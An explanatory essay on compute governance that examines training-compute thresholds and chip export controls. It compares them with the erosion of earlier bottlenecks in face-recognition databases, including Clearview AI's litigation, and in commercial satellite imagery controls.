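# How data bottlenecks on dangerous capabilities dissolved, and what that implies for compute governance

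## What a bottleneck is and why compute is used as one

Anyone who has a data file can make a perfect copy of it for almost nothing. Advanced AI chips are much harder to produce, because only a few factories in the world can make them, and those factories depend on machines that a single Dutch company, ASML, builds. Governments that want to slow, watch or steer artificial intelligence therefore restrict who may buy the chips, and they attach legal duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Such policies are called compute governance. "Compute" means computing power, whether as hardware or as a number of operations.

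A bottleneck is a scarce input that a capability requires, so whoever controls the input can limit the capability. This approach is older than AI. Databases, satellites, radio signals, mathematical methods and large computers have all served as bottlenecks at one time or another.

Erosion is the process by which a bottleneck stops limiting a capability. It can happen without any change in the law. An export rule, for example, can stay in force for years after foreign buyers have found another source and the bottleneck is gone. The date of its repeal is therefore a poor guide to when the government lost control.

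### Three ways a bottleneck ends

Users bypass a bottleneck when a substitute appears, which may be a supplier outside the controller's reach or a method that gets the same result with little or none of the scarce input. For AI chips, the substitute would be a factory that makes competitive chips without American or Dutch equipment, or a training method that needs far fewer chips.

A bottleneck can also disappear as technology improves and the scarce thing becomes common enough to buy in ordinary shops, so nobody needs a substitute. If gaming chips became good enough to train the leading models, for example, a rule covering only data-centre chips would no longer be effective.

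The controller can also abandon the bottleneck while the input is still scarce, perhaps because its exporters are losing sales or its own citizens want the product.

In practice, outgrowing, bypass and abandonment often overlap. A government may abandon a rule because users have already bypassed it. The distinction is still useful because the three give different amounts of warning. Outgrowing tends to follow trends in price and performance, so officials can see it coming and adjust the threshold. A bypass depends on people outside the controller's authority, and it can happen suddenly. Abandonment is a political choice, and on its own it is weak evidence about whether the technology was controllable. Smuggling fits none of these categories because it leaves the input scarce, though enough of it can make a control pointless.

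### The case for compute

Three technical inputs go into an AI model. Data is the raw material, such as text, images and measurements. Algorithms are the procedures for processing the data, including the model's design and training method. Compute is the processing power that carries out those procedures. Skilled people have to bring the three together, and some writers count these people as a fourth input.

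*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for picking compute out of this list, which is that compute matters to what a model can do and is easier to govern than the other inputs.

The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, and grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Chips improved more slowly, with the computing power a dollar buys doubling only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more, because doing so improved their models. Researchers had found scaling laws, regular relationships in which a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size rise. These laws are less reliable for predicting any particular skill, which can appear abruptly.

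The second part rests on four properties, and the authors rate each input, and the finished model, on all of them:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | People | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

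These ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements, but the reasons behind them are concrete.

Large training efforts are detectable because of their physical size. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a size that Amazon's cloud business had announced, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The buildings can cost billions of dollars, and they need permits and a power supply. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. A regulator could therefore start with satellite images and planning files. These would locate the buildings but show little about what happens inside, since most large data centres run ordinary computing and only the operator and its customers can know which jobs are AI.

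Chips are excludable, meaning that somebody can keep you from using them. To use a chip, you must own it or rent time on it, and whoever holds it can disconnect you. Chips are also what economists call rival goods, because a chip that is running my calculation is not available for yours.

Compute is quantifiable because chips can be counted and have specifications. The total for a training run is the number of chips, times the operations per second each is rated for, times the share of that speed the run achieves, times the number of seconds it lasts. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition. If each of those 20,000 chips is rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly right for an H100, and the run achieves 40 percent of this, the cluster performs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. It then needs about two weeks to reach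 10²⁵ FLOP and about 145 days to reach 10²⁶, both of which are totals that matter in law.

Because the supply of compute is concentrated, a handful of governments can make use of the other three properties. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon and took decades to develop. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. By comparison, each dual-use good (one with both civilian and military uses) on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

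The fourth property describes a market at a particular date, and Sastry and colleagues accept that the market could change. The others look like facts about hardware, but detectability applies only to hardware in bulk. A training run is conspicuous only if it needs thousands of chips in one place, and Sastry and colleagues list trends that make this less likely: better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given performance, hardware gets cheaper, and developers may learn to split one run across several smaller sites. Some models never needed much compute to begin with. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), by three of Sastry's co-authors, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. Its training took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. A rule strict enough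 to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones.

They answer that the most capable models keep improving too. Any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach, but as long as extra compute keeps improving models, the most capable ones will come from the few developers who can afford the most compute. On this view, compute governance is a way to govern the leading developers, and it is much less useful against those a few years behind.

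### Denial and thresholds

Governments use compute in two main ways, and these lean on different parts of the argument.

The first is denial. In October 2022 the United States prohibited the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, along with much of the equipment and software for making them. It updated the rules a year later and has revised them since. Denial treats compute as a bottleneck in the full sense, because it works only if the chips are scarce and the controlling country and its allies hold the supply. A customer who cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one over the internet, so proposals to make cloud companies check their customers' identities followed quickly.

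The second is the training compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a ban applies. A threshold that triggers only duties doesn't limit anyone's access to chips. It uses compute to identify the models that deserve attention before anyone has tested them. Compute hardly needs to be scarce for this purpose, but the number of operations must track how dangerous a model might be, and someone must be able to establish that number.

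A California law now in force defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. According to the National Law Review, a developer that exceeds this threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one, and developers with annual revenues above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

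The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the figure in California and New York, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). Models above it may count as posing "systemic" risk. The European threshold already shows how a fixed number can become outdated. In March 2024, Heim and colleagues counted three or four existing systems above it. By April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the European Commission had not committed to an update.

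A compute threshold can also become outdated by missing models it was meant to catch. When a White House executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, no publicly known model had reached it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

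David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the lower number on 30 November, saying that a federal cutoff at 10²⁵ FLOP would burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported. Sacks associated the leading models with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, at least ten times the figure McCandlish gave for most of Anthropic's. Both may be right about different companies, but it is hard for outsiders to tell because the laboratories generally keep these figures secret. McCandlish conceded that Anthropic does not know its competitors' numbers.

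The claim that compute is quantifiable has a gap. Counting the chips in a building doesn't show how many operations went into a particular model, and Sastry and colleagues note that methods for measuring those operations are not fully standardised. California's legislators seem to have seen the difficulty, since they told the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

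### What older controls can test

Compute governance is too young to have much of a record. The American chip controls date from 2022 and the White House's reporting threshold from 2023, so the case for them rests largely on the properties of chips rather than on results. Earlier controls on data and infrastructure have had longer to succeed or fail. Several covered things that looked very governable, such as satellites and supercomputers, which are large, easy to count and possible to withhold, and which few organisations could build at first. If such bottlenecks eroded anyway, then the four properties are not enough to keep a control working, and we have to ask what else mattered.

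How long a control lasts before it fails also matters. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may decide only *when* a capability spreads, and to whom, and that society will have to use the time to prepare. By that standard, a control that failed after ten years may have been a success if people used those years well.

The paper treats uranium as an encouraging precedent. Enriching uranium is slow, expensive and possible to monitor, much like training a large model, and decades of inspections and record-keeping have coincided with a low rate of proliferation. This is evidence that controlling a physical input can work. But the paper cautions that the comparison is limited, because uranium's radioactivity helps inspectors detect it at borders and in plants, while a chip in a suitcase emits no radiation.

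Data is harder to control than compute. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) explains that data is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, that it is often hard to keep people from getting it, and that anyone can copy it without loss and hide it on a small drive. The paper still argues that governments should try to govern data, partly because developers may run short of good public text between 2026 and 2032. A dataset that its owner has never released can be an effective bottleneck, but it tends to fail all at once, because posting it online makes it permanently available to everyone, whereas smuggling a thousand chips across a border supplies only those thousand chips.

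So losing control of a database or a published method should, by itself, be only weak evidence against controls on chips. Cases in which the scarce thing was a machine are closer parallels. But the chips are used to produce a trained model, which is itself a file of data. Once a developer releases the model or a thief takes it, a person with moderate skill can run it without paying for the training. Sastry and colleagues found no obvious counterpart to this in the history of nuclear weapons.

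## Face databases: the public supplied the pictures

A face recognition system needs pictures for two separate jobs. Engineers first train an algorithm on a large number of faces until it can tell whether two pictures show the same person. It hardly matters who is in this training set. To identify a stranger, the system also needs a gallery, a collection of pictures of people whose names the user knows or can look up. The user submits a photograph of the stranger, and the algorithm looks for the same face in the gallery. If the stranger isn't there, the search fails, however good the algorithm is.

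Training data and galleries of identified faces were both once bottlenecks. A police force with a million mugshots couldn't search them reliably with a poor algorithm, and a laboratory that had an excellent algorithm but no gallery could only compare one photograph with another. Training data became plentiful first.

### From the photo studio to the web

In 1964 Woodrow Bledsoe, funded by an undisclosed intelligence agency, tried to match a suspect's photograph to a book of mugshots by computer. The program processed about 40 pictures an hour. Faster methods followed, but they needed more data, and researchers had to hire models and photographers, control the lighting and label each face by hand. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) recounts this history in a survey of 133 face datasets created between 1976 and 2019.

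To relieve the shortage, the US Department of Defense and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, put $6.5 million into a dataset named FERET. Photographers collected 14,126 images of 1,199 people in 15 sessions between August 1993 and July 1996. If all the money went to the pictures, each one cost about $460. Researchers had to request the dataset, and the owners of several datasets from this era shipped copies on hard drives.

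FERET drew many researchers into the field, and commercial products began to appear around 2000. A change of lighting or pose, or a pair of glasses, could prevent these products from matching a face, and there was too little varied data to train them to handle such changes.

In 2007 researchers took pictures from the web instead. Their dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, had just over 13,000 images, so it was no bigger than FERET. But it showed people in ordinary light and poses, and nobody had to pay a photographer. Other groups soon collected faces from Google Image Search, Flickr, YouTube and Yahoo News, often without consent.

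In 2014 Facebook researchers trained a model called DeepFace on four million pictures of more than 4,000 people, all from the company's own site, so they didn't need to search the web. DeepFace was the first face recognition model to use deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. It scored 97.35 percent on the Labeled Faces in the Wild test, which was close to human performance and cut the previous best system's error by 27 percent. Google researchers followed in 2015 with FaceNet, which turns each face into a list of numbers so that pictures of the same person get similar lists. *MegaFace* (2015), which introduced a harder test, noted that several groups had already surpassed people on Labeled Faces in the Wild.

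Facebook and Google published their methods but not their pictures, so an outsider in 2015 knew how to build a good system but lacked the data. Microsoft researchers narrowed that gap a year later with *MS-Celeb-1M* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). They released 10 million web images, to their knowledge the largest public training set in the world, and challenged other researchers to recognise a million celebrities.

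Raji and Fried divide the history into four periods, and their figures show how late most of the growth came:

| Period | Datasets created | Average images per dataset | Largest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–1995, early research | 5 | 2,032 | 14,126 |
| 1996–2006, after FERET | 37 | 11,250 | 121,589 |
| 2007–2013, after Labeled Faces in the Wild | 33 | 46,308 | 750,000 |
| 2014 onwards, after DeepFace | 45 | 2,620,489 | 50,000,000 |

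The table's counts add up to 120 datasets, not 133, and its first average can't be right, since a set of 14,126 images would by itself pull the average of five sets above 2,800. These errors don't matter much because the trend is so steep. Average size roughly quadrupled between the second and third periods and then grew 57-fold. One enormous dataset inflates the last figure, but the average would still exceed a million without it. The survey covers only datasets available online, so it leaves out private collections like the one used to train DeepFace.

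Researchers stopped asking for consent as face databases grew. According to NIST's report on its test of commercial systems in 2000, the people in the pictures had volunteered to take part. Raji and Fried found that asking became unmanageable once researchers were collecting millions of faces. Some dataset creators tried to keep a little control by distributing links instead of pictures, or by making users sign terms. NIST went further and never released some of its test images. Developers had their algorithms scored on those images without receiving a copy. That control worked, but it suits a test better than a training set, because developers normally need their own copy of the data to train on.

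Publishers have also tried to take datasets back. Microsoft stopped distributing MS-Celeb-1M in 2019, but laboratories had already had three years to download it. Researchers went on using versions that others had derived from it, and the withdrawal did not affect algorithms already trained on the pictures.

### How the web became a gallery

Labeled Faces in the Wild tests whether a system can tell if two pictures show the same person. A good score didn't mean that the system could identify a stranger in a crowd, which requires comparing one picture with everyone in a gallery. *MegaFace* was meant to measure the difference by placing the correct face among up to a million others.

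An algorithm's false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people in which it wrongly reports a match. Multiplying this rate by the number of pictures of other people in a search gives the average number of false matches. At a rate of one in a million, checking a traveller against a passport photo will almost never produce a false match, but a search of a million pictures will produce about one, and a search of three billion will produce about 3,000. The operator can lower the rate by requiring a closer resemblance, but the system will then miss more true matches. A gallery of billions is therefore of little use without a very accurate algorithm, and the progress in training data helped make such a gallery worth collecting.

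Governments used to own the large face databases because they can require people to be photographed. Police take mugshots, and consulates and passport offices collect portraits. By 2013 NIST was testing commercial systems on 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people. No company could have required that many people to be photographed, but by then hundreds of millions of people had put their pictures online, often next to their names.

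Clearview AI, an American company founded in 2017, collected pictures of faces from public web pages. The Upper Tribunal, a British court, described how the system works in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). Automated programs scrape the pages, copying each image along with the page's address, any caption and, on social networks, the name on the profile. Software discards pictures without faces. An algorithm turns each remaining face into a list of numbers, much as FaceNet does, and stores similar lists close together to speed up the search. A customer who uploads a photograph gets back up to 120 similar pictures, each with a link to the page it came from.

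Clearview's customer follows the link and reads the person's name on the page. Clearview itself gives neither a name nor a percentage of confidence. The public had therefore taken and labelled the pictures, two jobs that governments used to pay for. Staying off social media protects someone only partly, because a friend's holiday photos can also identify them. Photos of relatives are less of a risk than relatives' DNA. A cousin's DNA sample can identify someone, but the face recognition algorithm doesn't group families together to any significant extent.

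The tribunal's account also shows that technical barriers kept scrapers out better than requests did. Many website owners use a file named robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away. Clearview's own general-purpose scraper complied, but its contractors' scrapers did not. Passwords stopped all of them. Clearview also took nothing from TikTok or Snapchat, because those sites' code made scraping awkward. These findings rest on evidence from November 2022 and may be out of date.

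Fortune reported in March 2020 that Clearview had 3 billion images. That was far more than any police database held, according to the company's marketing material as described in DeepLearning.AI's article *Steal Your Face*. The total passed 20 billion in March 2022, according to *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images* on the trade site Biometric Update. The site's later report, *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*, says the total reached 40 billion in November 2023 and 50 billion by June 2024. The site's current company profile, *Clearview AI*, gives more than 70 billion.

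All these figures come from Clearview and are for pictures, not people. Growth seems to have slowed. In 2022 the company estimated that it was adding 75 million images a day, or about 27 billion a year, but the gallery has grown by only about 30 billion in the three years since November 2023.

The search's accuracy in practice is less certain than the size of its database. The British judges accepted that Clearview had scored above 99 percent in a NIST test. But laboratory scores have misled people before. Raji and Fried cite eight London trials of face recognition between 2016 and 2018 in which 96 percent of the identifications were false.

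### What restraint bought

Google and Facebook were able to build this before Clearview. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said in 2011 that Google had developed face search and decided not to release it. By 2014 Facebook had an excellent face recognition algorithm and an enormous collection of named faces, but it never offered the public a way to look up strangers.

Facebook and Google both risked expensive lawsuits. Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue companies that collect their faceprints without consent. Facebook later settled a case under the Act for $650 million and Google settled one for $100 million, according to FindLaw's text of *In re: Clearview AI*, a 2026 appeal ruling. Neither company was selling a search engine for strangers' faces, and large firms still face suits under the Act over much milder products than that. In September 2026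 Apple failed to end a suit about the faceprints that iPhones use to sort their owners' photos, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*.

This restraint probably delayed face search, though not by very long. A small company could hardly have built a good face search engine before 2014, because the methods were still poor. Clearview started in 2017, and the public learned of it from The New York Times in January 2020. That makes a delay of three to six years, during which Congress did little. A bill to require consent for commercial face recognition was still pending in 2019. Voluntary restraint works only if everyone capable of building the technology exercises it, and each new public dataset and published method increased the number of people who could build face search.

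### What the law reached

The first attempts to stop Clearview came from other companies. Twitter demanded that it stop scraping, and Apple removed Clearview's app for breaking the rules of a programme for companies' internal software. Fortune reported that Clearview's clients at the time included Walmart and the National Basketball Association.

A lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in Illinois ended that side of the business. In a May 2022 settlement, Clearview accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to the gallery except in compliance with the Illinois Act. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re: Clearview AI*, wrote that its customers have since been only government agencies and their contractors. Shops and sports leagues lost a tool they had been using, so for them the law limited the capability itself.

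The settlement did much less for the people in the pictures. Afterwards Clearview set up what it called a geofence around Illinois, which blocked searches of photographs with location data from the state. It also stopped processing images from servers in Illinois or from web addresses containing words like "Chicago". But social networks usually strip location data from uploaded pictures, and when Clearview checked its images in January 2022, it found such data on only 2 percent of them. The geofence would normally miss a portrait of a Chicago resident on a social network hosted in California.

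Financial claims have restrained Clearview even less. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement of the nationwide class action against the company, which offered the people in its database a 23 percent stake, worth about $52 million at its January 2024 valuation. The settlement offered shares because Clearview had so little cash. The mediator, a retired judge, attested that the company couldn't pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. The settlement put no new limits on what Clearview could do. A group of states objected to this and asked for at least a nationwide way to opt out, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

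Hamilton's court threw out the settlement in July 2026, but did so because nobody had represented the people outside the few favoured states when the lawyers divided the money. The court sided with Clearview on the states' point, ruling that a fair settlement didn't have to include an order to stop, partly because the claims available outside Illinois were speculative. The plaintiffs had accused Clearview only of copying and analysing pictures that were already public, not of hacking or deceiving anyone.

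European regulators had a stronger law but more trouble enforcing it. IAPP (2022), a privacy professionals' association, reported that Italy had fined Clearview €20 million that year. In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined the company a little over £7.5 million and served an enforcement notice. Clearview had no office in Britain, and its trials with British clients, who ran 721 searches, had ended by March 2020. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no power over the company, but the Upper Tribunal ruled in October 2025 that he did. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge in October 2026. The British dispute over the Commissioner's power has lasted more than four years, during which Clearview's gallery has more than tripled.

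Much of the British case depends on whether Clearview monitors people's behaviour, because a foreign company comes under UK data protection law if its work relates to such monitoring. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's position that it doesn't monitor behaviour. The first tribunal partly agreed, reasoning that sorting faces by similarity is a mathematical exercise that reveals nothing about what anyone has done. But it thought Clearview's customers were monitoring people, since they use the results to work out where somebody was and with whom. The Upper Tribunal read the law more broadly, finding that automatically collecting and storing data for possible later use in profiling someone can count as monitoring even if nobody is watching.

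Clearview also argues that its work for foreign governments lies outside British law. The charity Privacy International replies that only states can claim that kind of immunity (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

Outside court, Clearview argues that its tool does good. In *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location of 34* (2026), Clearview AI announced that an operation with a child protection group had located 34 missing children and teenagers. Ukraine has used the system to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database*. The seller's press release doesn't establish how many of the children the police would have found anyway, but a search of billions of faces presumably helps in some cases. The dispute is over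 whether that benefit justifies including everyone else in the database. John Edwards, then the Information Commissioner, objected in the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) that the company had used people's images without their knowledge.

Government demand has grown. US Customs and Border Protection signed a deal with Clearview in February 2026 (ID Tech Wire, *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting*, 2026), and the immigration enforcement agency already had a $9.2 million contract. Kimery (2026) reported in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* that the company has also built a prototype that could follow a face search with automated research into the person's background and associates.

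A deletion order would threaten Clearview more than any fine so far. According to Burt, the company says such an order could end its business. Because so few of its pictures have location data, it would presumably struggle to find the British faces and remove only those.

Even that would close only one company. The ACLU's settlement keeps private buyers away from Clearview, but they can still buy face searches of the open web from PimEyes, a website that began in Poland and sells to anyone who pays. The Czech journalist Vlačihová discusses both companies in *60 miliard tváří* and judges that Europe's privacy law has so far worked badly against Clearview. Whatever the Court of Appeal decides, most of the photographs will still be on the web, where other companies can copy them.

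## Satellite imagery: rival suppliers entered the market

The scarce resource in satellite imagery was hardware, as it is with AI chips. Clearview could collect billions of faces without owning a camera, but photographing the ground from orbit requires a satellite and a rocket. In the 1960s, only the United States and the Soviet Union had cameras in space that could pick out military equipment.

The superpowers lost their monopoly because other countries built satellites and sold the images. American companies wanted to compete, and the US government gradually let them. But the government can still get companies to withhold images in wartime, and did so for much of 2026.

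### What the resolution figures mean

The usual measure of detail in a satellite image is its ground resolution, the width of the square of ground that one pixel covers. A typical car covers about eight square metres. In a 10-metre image each pixel covers 100 square metres, so the car is too small to make out, but an analyst can still see runways, harbours, large buildings and big ships. At 1 metre the car fills about eight pixels, which is enough to count the vehicles in a car park and tell most cars from lorries, or a fighter jet from a transport plane. At 0.3 metres the car fills about 90 pixels, and an analyst can often identify the model of an aircraft or see a hole in a roof.

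Military users also care how often a satellite passes over a place and how soon the image reaches them, because even an excellent image of a missile launcher won't help them hit it if the launcher has since moved.

### How the monopoly ended

By the mid-1960s, American spy satellites could photograph objects about a metre across. NASA launched Landsat 1, the first civilian satellite for imaging land, in 1972. Its resolution was about 80 metres, so each pixel covered nearly as much ground as a football pitch. The US government sold Landsat images to anyone, and they revealed few military secrets.

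France launched SPOT 1 in February 1986, and a French company sold its images, which had a resolution of 10 metres. Two months later a reactor at Chernobyl exploded, and news organisations used SPOT's images to show the damaged plant while Soviet officials were saying very little. The Soviet Union began selling 5-metre images in 1987, and Russia offered 2-metre images in 1992.

In 1992 the US Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act, which made it practical for private companies to get licences for their own satellites. Under a presidential directive of March 1994, officials were to look favourably on applications for satellites whose images would be no better than those already, or soon to be, for sale on the world market. In September 1999 the American company Space Imaging launched Ikonos, the first commercial satellite with a resolution of 1 metre.

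| Year of launch | Satellite | Country | Finest resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Landsat 1 | United States | 80 m |
| 1986 | SPOT 1 | France | 10 m |
| 1999 | Ikonos | United States | 1 m |
| 2001 | QuickBird | United States | 0.6 m |
| 2011 | Pléiades 1A | France | 0.7 m, sold as 0.5 m |
| 2014 | WorldView-3 | United States | 0.3 m |

A few governments therefore kept 1-metre images to themselves for more than thirty years. The cost and difficulty of building the satellites probably did more to protect that monopoly than any law, since American rules never bound France or Russia.

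After 2010, small, cheap satellites made frequent coverage possible. The Californian company Planet Labs has roughly 200 satellites, which, according to The National (2026), can photograph all the world's land every day. Most of them have a resolution of only 3 or 4 metres, but no rival company covers so much ground so often.

Commercial radar satellites also appeared. They send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Iceye, a Finnish company, could build 25 of them a year and planned to reach about 40 by late 2026, according to Arctic Today's *ICEYE sees role as Europe's defense space-intelligence linchpin*.

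Governments with little experience in satellite imaging can now buy much of what they need. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, counts five Pakistani imaging satellites launched in 16 months, all on Chinese rockets. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres, made in partnership with Iceye.

### The American controls

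American controls start with licensing. An American company can't legally operate a private imaging satellite without a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

For years the licences limited the resolution of the images companies could sell. The American satellite GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, could resolve details of 0.41 metres, but its owner had to degrade the images to 0.5 metres for ordinary customers. In 2014 the Commerce Department, NOAA's parent agency, relaxed the limit to 0.25 metres.

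Licences also allow shutter control, in which the government orders a satellite company to stop collecting or selling images of a place for national security reasons. Because the order doesn't go to a newspaper, it is largely protected from free-speech challenges. Yet the government had never formally used this power, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), a *Columbia Journalism Review* article published ten weeks into the war on Iran.

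When the United States went to war in Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon paid Space Imaging about $1.9 million a month for all of the Ikonos satellite's available time over the country. No other commercial satellite could then photograph Afghanistan at high resolution, so one contract was enough to keep such pictures from everyone else. That advantage began to end the same month, when a rival satellite, QuickBird, reached orbit. To get the same result today, the Pentagon would need contracts with companies in several countries, including Chinese ones that might refuse.

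### Israel and the two-metre limit

In 1996 Congress made the resolution limit on American satellite images of Israel depend on foreign competition. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment allows American companies to collect or sell these images only if the images are "no more detailed or precise" than those available from commercial sources, which officials took to mean foreign ones. The analyst Matt Korda pointed out to NPR (2023) that no such limit protected the United States itself.

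NOAA set the figure at 2 metres in 1998 and applied it to every kind of sensor, according to a briefing by Brothers (2020), a NOAA official. At that resolution a car fills about two pixels.

The limit should have loosened as foreign satellites improved, but it stayed where it was until officials formally found that better foreign images were available, and they were slow to do so. The first Pléiades satellite reached orbit in December 2011, and foreign companies came to sell images of Israel and the Palestinian territories at 0.4 to 0.7 metres, according to *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel*, published by the Palestinian policy network Al-Shabaka. NOAA published a finding on foreign availability in October 2018, but the limit remained at 2 metres.

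Two archaeologists, Michael Fradley and Andrea Zerbini, campaigned to change the limit because the coarse images were hampering their research on the region's ancient sites. *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant* (Fradley, 2020) reported that NOAA's advisers heard of the new 0.4-metre limit in June 2020. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *New Limits on Satellite Imaging of Israel*, the department adopted that limit the next month after finding that 0.4-metre images were "readily and consistently available" from foreign sellers. The change allowed 25 times as many pixels for the same area.

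So the official limit lagged behind the foreign satellites by more than eight years, during which a foreign army could buy detailed images from France. The limit mostly deprived people who relied on cheap or free images, because services such as Google Earth also had to show the area in poor detail. American companies lost sales as well.

The limit still exists. Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue* reported that American companies could sell images of Israel no finer than 0.4 metres when Hamas attacked in October 2023. The WorldView-3 satellite could capture finer images, at 0.3 metres.

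### The rule of 2020

In May 2020 NOAA began to sort all its licences by what other suppliers could offer. A draft from the year before would have divided satellites into low and high risk, but the final rule dropped those categories, according to The Space Review. It has three tiers, which NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023) defines by comparing each satellite's data with the data already available:

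| Tier | Who else offers substantially the same images | Controls beyond the basic licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppliers that NOAA doesn't license, such as foreign companies | None |
| 2 | Only other companies with NOAA licences | Shutter control |
| 3 | Nobody | Shutter control, and temporary conditions for up to three years |

American companies are allowed to sell any image that customers can buy abroad. Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy group, told Breaking Defense (2020) that much of the burden had moved from the companies to the national security agencies. A military base that once relied on NOAA to restrict images of its equipment now has to put that equipment under a roof.

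The Pentagon won temporary limits on the most advanced satellites. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that, at the Pentagon's insistence, the 2020 rules capped the resolution of radar images that American companies could sell to anyone except the US government. The first group of temporary conditions expired on 19 July 2023. NOAA removed 39 of them, including all those on X-band radar, whose frequencies give the sharpest images. It dropped some limits on how often satellites could photograph the same place and on photographing other objects in space. For certain kinds of imaging, it also shrank the restricted areas to less than 1 percent of the Earth's surface.

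The radar company Umbra, which had been selling 25-centimetre images, promptly released one at 16 centimetres and called it the sharpest commercial satellite image ever published, according to Defense Daily. Three years of limits had given the Pentagon some time to adapt. They may also have driven customers away from American radar companies, since Iceye was selling radar images from Finland throughout.

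### Withholding images in wartime

The US government kept considerable influence under the looser rules, partly because it buys so many images itself. In March 2025, when President Trump paused aid to Ukraine, his administration also suspended Ukraine's access to an online platform of commercial images that the US government had paid for. This immediately cut Ukraine off from a large American collection without stopping any satellite from taking pictures. The suspension was brief, and Ukraine had other sources, including an Iceye satellite that Ukrainian donors had paid for in 2022.

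A much longer restriction followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first days of the war, reporters used Planet's images to document damage to American bases and a strike on an Iranian school. On 6 March, Planet announced a 96-hour delay for new images of the Gulf states, but not of Iran, according to an AFP report carried by Space War. Within a week it had lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. At that point, Planet and its main American rival, Vantor (formerly Maxar), said no government had ordered them to do anything, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

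On 4 April Planet told customers that the US government had asked all imagery providers to withhold pictures of the conflict region indefinitely, and that it would comply. Shakil (2026) reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* that the ban reached back to 9 March, with case-by-case exceptions for urgent needs and the public interest. Vantor said the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own policy.

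Planet described the government's request as voluntary, and nobody invoked shutter control. The companies still had a strong reason to agree, because the US government is their largest customer, as the Ukrainian news site Militarnyi noted in *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

Planet's satellites kept photographing the region, and the company stored the images. It reopened the archive around the start of July, after nearly four months, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Access seems to have remained patchy. The United States resumed its attacks on Iran on 7 July, and in late November Militarnyi described Planet's service as only partly restored. The restrictions had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where aid groups use the images to assess damage to civilian areas.

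### Who went without

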